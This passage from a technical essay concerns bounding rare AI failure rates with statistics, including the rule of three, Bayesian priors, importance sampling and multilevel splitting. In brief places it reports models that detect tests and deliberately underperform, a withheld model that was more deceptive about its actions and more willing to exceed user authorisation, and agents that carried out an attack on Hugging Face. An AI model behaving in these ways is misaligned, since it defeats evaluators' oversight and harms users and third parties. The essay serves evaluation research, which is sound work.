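|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Programming | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Medical questions | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The largest ratio is 3, so 10,000 clean trials give a bound of 9 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. For example, if the system fails only on medical questions, the test's roughly 1,000 medical questions bound the failure rate on them at 3 in 1,000. Such questions make up 30% of real traffic, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 9 in 10,000.

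If the test left out a type of message completely, M is infinite and the correction gives no bound. The evaluator can still get a bound by treating the missing type separately and assuming that the system always fails on it. If that type makes up 2% of real traffic, the bound on the failure rate for all traffic can't fall below 2%, however many other prompts the system passes.

The corrections for clusters, misses and changed conditions multiply together. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each and no flags, the judge catches 80% of failures, and M, the correction for changed conditions, is 3. The rule of three, applied to all 100,000 responses, gives a bound of 0.003%. Treating each prompt as one sample raises the bound to 0.3%. Dividing by 0.8 for missed failures and multiplying by 3 for changed conditions raises it to about 1.1%, which is 375 times the first figure.

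For a conventional program, the tester may be able to learn how a new profile affects the code. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the code runs, and in some cases derives a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. A language model runs largely the same code for every prompt, so counting how often each segment runs would reveal little about which prompts cause failures.

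Comparing prompts doesn't give a value for M either. Kaur compared prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between them and the real messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may be closer to what attackers send. But M is the largest ratio for any prompt, so an average similarity doesn't determine it.

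### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Adversarial users can make M very large because they look for prompts that cause failures and then repeat them. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, has a probability of one in a billion under the test distribution. If someone posts it online and it comes to make up one in 10,000 real messages, M is at least 100,000. Even 10 million clean trials would then give a bound no better than 3%.

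Human attackers hired by the developer can search for such prompts before release, but their attempts are not independent draws from what later attackers will try. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person or random seed and no information shared with the first.

M can also be very large if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. For such a model, the conditions of a trial include both the prompt and any clues that it is a test. Suppose the model classifies 0.1% of test trials and 99% of real conversations as real use. M is then 990. A test with 10,000 clean trials includes only about ten in which the model behaved as it would in use, and the bound is about 30%.

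If the model recognises every test, M is infinite and more clean trials don't bound the failure rate in real use. Replaying real conversations can remove clues from the prompts, but the bound applies to real use only if the model can't distinguish the replay from real use by any other means.

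## How far testing alone can reach, and what prior evidence adds

Even when trials are independent, the judge makes no mistakes and the test matches real use, a developer may be unable to run enough trials. Flight software engineers met this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known requirement for civil airliners: fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. The requirement excluded software faults, but they argue that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify every other risk. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

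### Three billion hours without a failure

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a target ten times stricter, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight.

Their argument treats the program as a black box. The tester feeds it inputs like those it will receive in service and checks the outputs. If each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, failures occur at random at a constant average rate, and the tester can learn about that rate only from time spent running the program. At Butler and Finelli's target rate, the program fails on average once every 10^10 hours.

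| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a target takes about three times the mean time between failures at that target rate, even if no failures occur during the test. Testing several copies in parallel shortens the wait, but Butler and Finelli thought equipment costs would rarely allow more than ten.

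They also considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so those that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

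Redundancy looks more promising if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a majority vote decides each output, and each version fails once in a million executions. With independent failures, two or more versions fail together about three times in 10^12 executions, or about 10^-8 per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the hourly rate could be as high as 10^-2.

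Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same could be true of a language model and the checker that reviews its responses.

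### Why a clean record gives only even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean test says about the next stretch of use. They used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. If p is the failure rate per trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n and the chance of 2n clean trials is (1 − p)^(2n). Averaging each over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1) and 1/(2n + 1). The chance that the next n trials are clean, given that the first n were, is therefore

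(n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 1/2.

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of completing another billion.

But the uniform prior is very pessimistic about a carefully built system. Before any testing, it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is "rather unrealistic", and they work through a more informed one. In their example, an assessor wants a 50% chance that the system will survive a million hours, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One prior that gives this result already puts the chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

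### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have a much easier target than flight software, but testing alone is still not enough. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

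Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so test driving can show a low injury rate much sooner than a low death rate. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

### What cheap parallel runs change

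Butler and Finelli noticed an exception to their own argument for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The average testing time is the time needed to test one input, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the allowed chance of failure per mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 16 months. They ruled out the exception for flight control, which needs at least ten inputs a second.

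A language model fits the exception better. Each message or task can count as one trial, and a developer can run thousands of identical copies without building an aircraft computer for each. The cost of a run depends on its length and the price per token (a word or part of a word). If a million tokens cost $5, for example, a short exchange of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, and an agentic run of two million tokens, in which the model works through many steps with tools, costs $10.

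The table adds 20% for a judge to assess the results. That share comes from OpenAI's estimate of how much its own monitoring adds to the computing it monitors, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Short exchanges | Agentic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3 million | $18,000 | $36 million |
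| One in a billion | 3 billion | $18 million | $36 billion |

At these prices, a large developer could afford to test for a failure rate of one in a billion in short exchanges. For agentic runs, testing for even one in a million is expensive. Time is less of an obstacle, because 10,000 copies working in parallel can finish three million hour-long runs in 12.5 days.

But a system that is cheap to run also tends to be used heavily. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day would still fail 2.5 times a day at a rate of one failure per billion messages. To show that the service fails less than once a year, the developer would need to test it on three years' worth of traffic without a failure, which would cost about $16 billion.

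Even when computing is cheap, judging the responses takes a lot of human time. Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. A person who spent a minute on each of three million responses would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Testing also requires independent prompts that resemble real use, which cheap computing doesn't supply.

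### Assuming the worst about what we don't know

If most of the confidence has to come from the prior, the assessor needs a prior with good evidence behind it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to autonomous cars, arguing that knowledge from before road testing could bring substantial advantages if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. Their method is a variant of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a small part of a prior and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest.

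Suppose the required limit on the failure rate p is L, and the assessor has confidence t that p is no higher than some lower rate e. After n trials without a failure, we want the lowest probability that p ≤ L across all priors consistent with that confidence.

Each possible rate counts in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would give a clean test. The worst prior gives as little weight as possible to rates that meet the limit and as much as possible to rates that don't. The share t has to lie at or below e, and it carries least weight at e itself, where a clean test is least likely. The remaining 1 − t does most harm just above L, where the system breaks the limit but still has the best chance of a clean test. The lowest possible probability that the system meets the limit is therefore

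t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − L)^n].

For this to be at least 95%, the first term in the brackets must be at least 19 times the second. When e and L are small, that requires

n ≥ ln(19(1 − t)/t) / (L − e).

For a limit of one in a million, 90% prior confidence and an e of one in ten million, the numerator is ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) = 0.747 and the denominator is 9 × 10^-7, so about 830,000 failure-free trials are enough.

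| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million | Clean trials for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 75% | 2.1 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three needs 3.0 million trials and no prior, which is slightly fewer trials than an assessor needs when starting with 50% prior confidence. The Bayesian approach can need more trials because its result, unlike a confidence level, is the probability that this particular system meets the limit. Prior confidence starts to reduce the number of trials at about 56%, and at 95% the assessor already believes the conclusion, so the test is unnecessary.

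The assessor must also have prior confidence that the failure rate is clearly below the limit. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most half the limit needs 1.5 million clean trials. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the rate is within the limit, no number of clean trials is guaranteed to raise that confidence, because the worst-case prior puts the failure rates of good and bad systems too close together for a test to distinguish them.

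For self-driving cars, being 90% confident before testing that the death rate is a tenth of the human one would cut the required test driving from 275 million miles to about 76 million. That is still nearly 60 times the distance Google's fleet had driven.

The same approach improves on the even odds from a uniform prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. With the 90% prior above, a system that has completed 830,000 trials without failure has at least about a 90% chance of completing another 830,000. Before the test, the worst-case chance of completing 830,000 was 83%, so most of the confidence again comes from the prior.

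A failure during the test can invalidate the claim. "At most one in ten million" includes zero, so all of the assessor's 90% probability might rest on the system being perfect. One failure rules out a perfect system, and in the worst case only systems that break the limit remain possible. If the assessor could instead assign the 90% to a rate of exactly one in ten million, one failure would raise the requirement from 830,000 trials to 3.4 million. Salako and Zhao (2023) likewise find that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

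The method is conservative about everything except t, the assessor's prior confidence. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 44% chance of completing 830,000 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for three million trials. If the assessor claimed 90% confidence but had grounds for only 50%, the worst-case probability after the shorter test would be 68% instead of 95%.

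### Where 90% confidence could come from

The developer's record is one possible source of prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development process succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n previous attempts succeeded and the assessor began with a uniform prior on its success rate. Eight successes in eight attempts would give 90%.

In the example above, a success would be an earlier model with a failure rate of at most one in ten million. Showing that takes 30 million trials without a failure per model, which a service with 2.5 billion messages a day handles in about 17 minutes. So for failures that it can reliably detect in real traffic, a large developer could build up the kind of record that flight-software engineers in 1993 lacked.

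The record helps only if the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects, and they call the history of their field "strewn with very strong claims" for particular methods. An assessor who expects a new model to be at least as well aligned as its predecessor can be wrong. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a 2026 blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about its own actions and more willing to exceed what users had authorised.

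Evidence about how a model works might be better than a record of test results, because it could apply to inputs that no test includes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Good results would justify more confidence, but the bound requires confidence in a failure rate. An assessor could be 90% sure that training never rewarded subversion and still have little idea whether the failure rate is one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

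Engineers of conventional software sometimes avoid this difficulty by arguing that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a particular environment. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, restrict this argument to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A language model is a poor candidate because, when it samples each word at random from its full vocabulary, every response has some chance of being produced, including harmful ones.

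A simple barrier around the model is a better candidate for high prior confidence. A small program that blocks all network connections is much easier to inspect thoroughly than a trained model, so a developer could claim high prior confidence about that one kind of failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety functions into simple subsystems for this reason. They also warn that a proof covers a description of a system, which the real system may not match. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that the July attack on Hugging Face, which its own agents carried out, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. So even confidence in a barrier needs testing, and 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in ten million for the model itself seems, for now, to be a matter of opinion.

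### Numbers in current safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case would be the natural place for a claim such as "below one in a million, with 95% confidence".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

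Two press accounts of the guidelines describe procedures and safeguards but don't mention a failure rate with a confidence level. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that a second team member writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block a run, and use monitors that miss few misaligned actions. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has set a target of 30 minutes for its monitoring to raise an alert. A fast alert limits the damage from a failure that the monitor catches, but it doesn't bound how often failures occur or how many the monitor misses.

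Aviation, the source of A-basis values, doesn't provide such a number for software either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance for airborne software, which sets no numerical requirements for software errors on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. He expects standards to omit quantification because it probably isn't possible in every case, so developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

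Littlewood and Strigini's paper cites British nuclear regulators' guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety the plant needs has to come from separate mechanisms. An AI developer could adopt the same limit, which testing can feasibly support. Doing so takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would cost about $360,000 for agentic runs at the prices assumed earlier.

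## Importance sampling and multilevel splitting: estimating what direct sampling misses

At the prices in the last section, testing an AI agent for a failure rate of one in a million costs $36 million, and nearly all of that pays for runs without a failure. Two statistical methods can reduce this cost. Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for that change, while multilevel splitting approaches failures in stages. Both can estimate rates far too small for direct sampling, but neither can certify a low rate more cheaply without an assumption about where the failures lie.

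### Reweighting the samples

Suppose a model fails only on medical questions, which make up 1% of real messages, and gets 1% of them wrong. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 messages drawn from real traffic would probably contain no failures. If the evaluator makes half of the 1,000 test messages medical, about five should fail. Medical questions are 50 times as common in this test as in real traffic, so each failure should count as 1/50 of a failure. With five failures, the estimated overall failure rate is (5 × 1/50)/1,000, or one in 10,000.

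Here the real traffic is the target distribution P and the test is the proposal distribution Q. Each sample x gets an importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is 0.02 for medical questions and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for everything else. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n samples is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

To check that this is unbiased, we average one term over everything the proposal can produce:

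Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x)h(x) = p.

The Q's cancel, so the average equals the true failure rate as long as the proposal gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. If the proposal can never produce a particular failure, the estimate omits that failure no matter how many samples the evaluator takes.

The evaluator must also be able to calculate the weights. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) covers systems whose logic is unknown, but it still assumes that the tester knows the input distribution and can change it. Anyone with access to a language model can calculate the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message.

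The likely error of a single run depends on the variance, which is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × [Σ P(x)²h(x)/Q(x) − p²].

With direct sampling, Q equals P and the variance reduces to p(1 − p)/n. Compared with direct sampling, a failure adds a hundredth as much to the sum if the proposal makes it 100 times as common, and 100 times as much if the proposal makes it a hundredth as common.

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target does, so Q(x) = P(x)h(x)/p. Every weight is then exactly p, so a single sample gives p. Nobody can use this proposal, because calculating its weights requires knowing p, but a good proposal resembles it by producing failures often and in roughly the target's proportions. Arief and colleagues warn that having more failures in the sample doesn't by itself make the estimate better than one from direct sampling.

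### How many samples the weights demand

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples a given proposal needs. A failure x drawn from the target has probability P(x)/p under the ideal proposal and Q(x) under the actual one. The average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. The required sample size is roughly e^D, as long as the logarithm doesn't vary much from failure to failure. With far fewer samples, the estimated failure rate will probably be too low.

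For direct sampling, the ratio is 1/p for every failure, so e^D is also 1/p, which means a million samples for a failure rate of one in a million. For the ideal proposal, D is zero, so e^D is 1.

A good proposal can come remarkably close to the ideal. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10^-17, so direct sampling would need about 10^17 sets of tosses. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, e^D is only about 5, and 1,000 sets give a relative error of about 7%. (Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example but print 10^45 samples for direct sampling and 10^28 for the biased coin. The binomial formula gives the much smaller numbers here.)

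Another of their examples shows how the method can fail. The target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the proposal is a fair coin, and the quantity to estimate is the average weight, whose true value is 1. Each sample is 100 tosses of the fair coin, which usually give about 50 heads. A sample with 50 heads has a weight of about 0.00016. A sample with 70 heads, which is typical of the target, has a weight of about 3,700, but the fair coin gives 70 or more heads only four times in 100,000. In about two out of five runs of 1,000 samples, no sample has more than 65 heads, and the average estimate in those runs is 0.16 instead of 1.

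In this problem, called weight degeneracy, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and the right answer depends on a few very large ones that the sample probably doesn't contain. Here e^D is about 3,700, but typical weights differ from that by a factor of up to about 50, so the threshold isn't sharp. A sample size based on the variance would be about 2.8 million, because the variance is very sensitive to the largest weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can be infinite when D is finite, since taking logarithms reduces the effect of rare, very large weights.

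Long outputs make degeneracy worse because the log ratios for successive words add up. If they average 0.05 per word, D is 10 for a 200-word response, which requires about 22,000 samples. For a 500-word response, D is 25, which requires about 70 billion samples.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, study how accurately a proposal has to be aimed. In their main example, the inputs are independent, normally distributed measurements, and the system fails when a certain weighted sum of them is too high. The proposal moves the average input towards failure. If it moves in a direction that is off by an angle θ, but by the best distance for that direction, then

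D = ln(1/p) − (m² × cos²θ)/2,

where m is the average value of the weighted sum among failures, in standard deviations. For a failure rate of one in a million, m is 4.95.

| Error in the direction | Approximate sample size, e^D |
|---|---|
| 0° | 5 |
| 30° | 100 |
| 45° | 2,200 |
| 60° | 47,000 |
| 90° | 1,000,000 |

If the direction is 90° off, the best distance is zero and the method becomes direct sampling. With 100 measurements, a random direction is usually more than 80° off, so an evaluator who doesn't know where the failures lie would gain almost nothing over direct sampling. Beh and colleagues also conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster than even a well-aimed proposal when there are enough samples for direct sampling to work.

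### A failure that the proposal misses

Suppose a system has two types of failure, A and B, and the evaluator, unaware of type B, has built a proposal distribution that produces type A very often.

| Failure type | Probability in use | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The true failure rate is 1.1 × 10^-5. In a test of 1,000 samples, about 500 are type A failures, and the chance of seeing no type B failure is 0.99999^1,000, or 99%. So in about 99 runs out of 100, the evaluator reports a rate of 10^-6, one eleventh of the true rate, with a standard error of about 3%.

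The estimator is still unbiased because rare overestimates offset the underestimates. About one run in 100 contains a type B failure, whose weight of 1 adds 1/1,000 to the estimate. The estimate from such a run is about 0.001, or 90 times the true rate. The average over all runs is about 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or 1.1 × 10^-5, which matches the true rate. But an evaluator who tests only once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

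The variance formula gives a true standard error of about 10^-4, which is nine times the failure rate and almost the same as for direct sampling. The 3% is much smaller because the evaluator calculates it from samples that contain no type B failures. Direct sampling with 1,000 trials and no failures would give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is loose but correct.

Repeating the test is unlikely to reveal the problem, since ten runs will all miss type B about 90% of the time. Checking the weights doesn't reveal it either. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a small estimated variance is unreliable evidence that an importance-sampling estimate has converged, and they suggest checking whether the largest weight is less than about 1% of the total. Here it is about 0.2%, so the estimate passes the weight check. They acknowledge that their check can fail and give a counterexample of the same kind,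 in which one point that the proposal rarely produces carries half of the target's probability.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that importance sampling with a normal distribution can underestimate the failure rate by missing a failure region. Suppose a system fails if a standard normal input is above 4 or below −3. An evaluator who knows only about the upper region might centre the proposal on 4. The estimate would then settle at about 3 in 100,000, the probability of exceeding 4, because the proposal produces a value below −3 only about once in a trillion samples. The true failure rate is about 44 times as high.

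They also tested the cross-entropy method, which adjusts a proposal in rounds to fit the failures found. The system had two failure regions. A simple version of the method found only one and underestimated the failure rate by about half, while reporting a relative error below 5% in most cases. A more flexible version that could aim at two regions at once did well. Angell and colleagues use an adapted cross-entropy method to tune their proposals for language models, so their estimates also depend on whether the tuning samples include the important kinds of failure.

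Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that missing a failure region is sometimes harmless. If type B in the example instead had a probability of one in 100 million under both distributions, the true standard error with 1,000 samples would be about three times the failure rate, which suggests that the estimate is worthless. But the standard error is that large because of type B failures, which would appear in only one run in 100,000. The other runs would miss just 1% of the true rate.

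Bai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems with light-tailed distributions, targeting the most probable failures is enough if the sample isn't too large. This helps when finding every failure region is impractical, but they consider the usual variance criteria safer when finding them all is feasible. The evaluator still has to know that the failures already found are the most probable ones. In the original example, type B was ten times as common as type A, but a typical sample would not have shown this.

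### Reaching a rare failure in stages

If the target and the proposal are too far apart, an evaluator can go from one to the other in smaller steps, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests. Multilevel splitting also works in steps, but it doesn't need importance weights. It needs a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure threshold L_K. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

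p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

To estimate a rate of one in a million, the evaluator might start with 1,000 random inputs, called particles, and set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. The evaluator discards the other 900 and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. The evaluator then changes each copy through a series of small random moves, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. The moves follow a rule that keeps the particles distributed according to the target distribution restricted to inputs above that level. The next level is the score that the top 100 of the new particles reach. If every stage has a probability of 0.1, six stages give 0.1^6, or one in a million.

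Under ideal conditions, the particles at each stage are independent draws from the target distribution above the current level. The relative variance of each stage is then (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The total over six stages is about 0.054, so the relative error is its square root, about 23%. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, samples to match this error.

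Six stages of 1,000 particles take more than 6,000 runs of the system because each random move needs a run to calculate the new score. If every particle makes 1,000 moves in each of the five rounds, the moves take 5 million runs, about a quarter of the 18 million needed for direct sampling. The reduction is much larger for rarer failures. At a failure rate of one in a billion, nine stages take about 8 million runs, compared with 12 billion direct samples for the same accuracy.

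*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was an early application of splitting to neural networks. One of its tests used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had checked 500 properties of this network by formal verification, which proves whether any input can violate a property, and found that 172 could be violated. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per particle at each stage, splitting found violations of all 172 properties and none of the other 328. Direct sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for direct sampling.

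Splitting and direct sampling gave matching estimates for properties whose violations were common enough for direct sampling to find. They also agreed on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, far smaller than current language models. Where direct sampling found no violations, it couldn't confirm the size of the splitting estimates, although formal verification confirmed that violations existed.

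When no violation is possible, splitting would keep raising its levels forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero is only an estimate and doesn't give an upper bound with stated confidence. They note that the method may miss failures in a region less probable than the minimum, which matters if an adversary is looking for such failures.

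Splitting is unbiased if the particles are perfect draws at every stage and the score varies continuously. In practice, copied particles still resemble their originals unless they make enough moves. A pass/fail judge provides no intermediate levels, and a judge with five possible scores provides very few. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a language model's internal activations and assumes a fitted distribution for them, so any error in that fit can bias the result.

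Splitting can also miss a type of failure. If small moves can't get from one failure region to another, the particles explore only the regions the early survivors happened to reach. The early stages also can't select for a failure that occurs without a gradual rise in the score. In Arief and colleagues' test with two failure regions, splitting underestimated the failure rate by 30% to 40%.

### Why a clean test certifies no more than direct sampling

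A common protection against missed failures is to mix samples from the target into the proposal. Suppose each complete sample comes from the target with probability a, and otherwise from a distribution R that the evaluator has designed to produce failures. Then Q(x) = aP(x) + (1 − a)R(x), and every weight is at most

P(x)/(aP(x)) = 1/a.

If half of the samples come from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 2, even for a failure that the sampling missed. At worst, the evaluator needs about twice as many samples as with direct sampling.

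To limit a response's weight to 1/a, the mixing has to apply to whole samples. Angell and colleagues mix in the target one token at a time, which limits only each token's ratio to 1/a. With a at 0.5, a 100-token response could have a weight as high as 2^100, or about 10^30.

Now suppose that N samples from the whole-sample mixture contain no failures. No output is more than 1/a times as likely in use as in this test, so the earlier correction for a test that differs from real use applies, with M = 1/a:

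p ≤ 3/(aN).

Since a is at most 1, this limit is never better than the 3/N from direct sampling. If a is 0.5, certifying a limit of one in a million takes 6 million samples with no failures, instead of 3 million.

No proposal can get around this limit for every possible set of failures. We can divide everything the system could do into a million groups, each with a one-in-a-million probability in use. The proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to 1, so it must give at least one group a probability of one in a million or less. If the system fails on exactly that group, a test with no failures is at least as likely as with direct sampling. A certificate that has to hold wherever the failures lie therefore needs at least as many samples as direct sampling.

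The evaluator could instead choose each input based on earlier results, as splitting does. But if the scores of the clean runs don't indicate where the failures are, N runs can test at most N of the million groups. A 95% chance of hitting the failing group then takes at least 950,000 runs, about a third of the number needed for direct sampling. Achieving that minimum requires the evaluator to know the groups and never test the same one twice.

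The limit also applies when the test finds failures. With 1,000 samples, half of them drawn from the target distribution, an evaluator might estimate that type A failures occur once in a million uses. If no other failures appear, the 95% upper bound on all other types together is still 3/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.6%.

### Assumptions that could justify a tighter bound

Arief and colleagues get a tighter upper bound by assuming "orthogonal monotonicity", which means that if an input causes a failure, any input at least as extreme on every measurement also causes one. Any input that is no more extreme than a safe one on any measurement is therefore also safe. For example, if a self-driving car avoids a crash when the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² for three seconds, the assumption implies that it would also avoid one at 4 m/s² for two seconds.

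Each safe test therefore clears a block of milder inputs. Arief and colleagues' method counts every input that no test has cleared as a failure, though many may be safe. This enlarged failure region contains all the real failures, so its probability can't be lower than the true failure rate. Because the evaluator knows its boundary, they can aim a proposal at every part of the region. Importance sampling then estimates the region's probability reliably, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from a small sampling error.

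The blocks leave a boundary with many corners, and the proposal has to cover all of them. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary that still encloses every uncleared input. In one simulation, a self-driving car followed another car whose driver changed acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. The simpler boundary reduced the number of points the proposal had to target from 5,644 to 42. They calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while direct sampling would take 3.7 months.

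The method's guarantee doesn't fully cover that simulation, which Arief and colleagues describe only as close to orthogonally monotone. A tester can disprove the assumption of monotonicity by finding a safe input that is more extreme than a failing one. But evidence for the assumption, like evidence for an assumed distribution, has to come from outside the tests, such as from the physics of braking.

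For tasks that aren't orthogonally monotone, such as answering prompts, Arief and colleagues suggest training a model to convert the inputs into a form that is. The evaluator would then have to show that the conversion puts unseen failures on the right side of the boundary. If it put even one type of failure on the wrong side, the bound could be too low for the same reason as the estimate that missed type B.

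## Estimating how often rare inputs trigger a behaviour

Importance sampling requires the probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users' messages. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead used artificial input distributions whose probabilities they knew. They chose outputs too rare to appear in a small sample but common enough to count in a very large one, so they could compare each estimate with the true rate. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and appeared at ICLR 2025.

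### The problem and the test

Let M be a model, x an input drawn from a distribution D, and C a rule that gives 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Low-probability estimation means estimating

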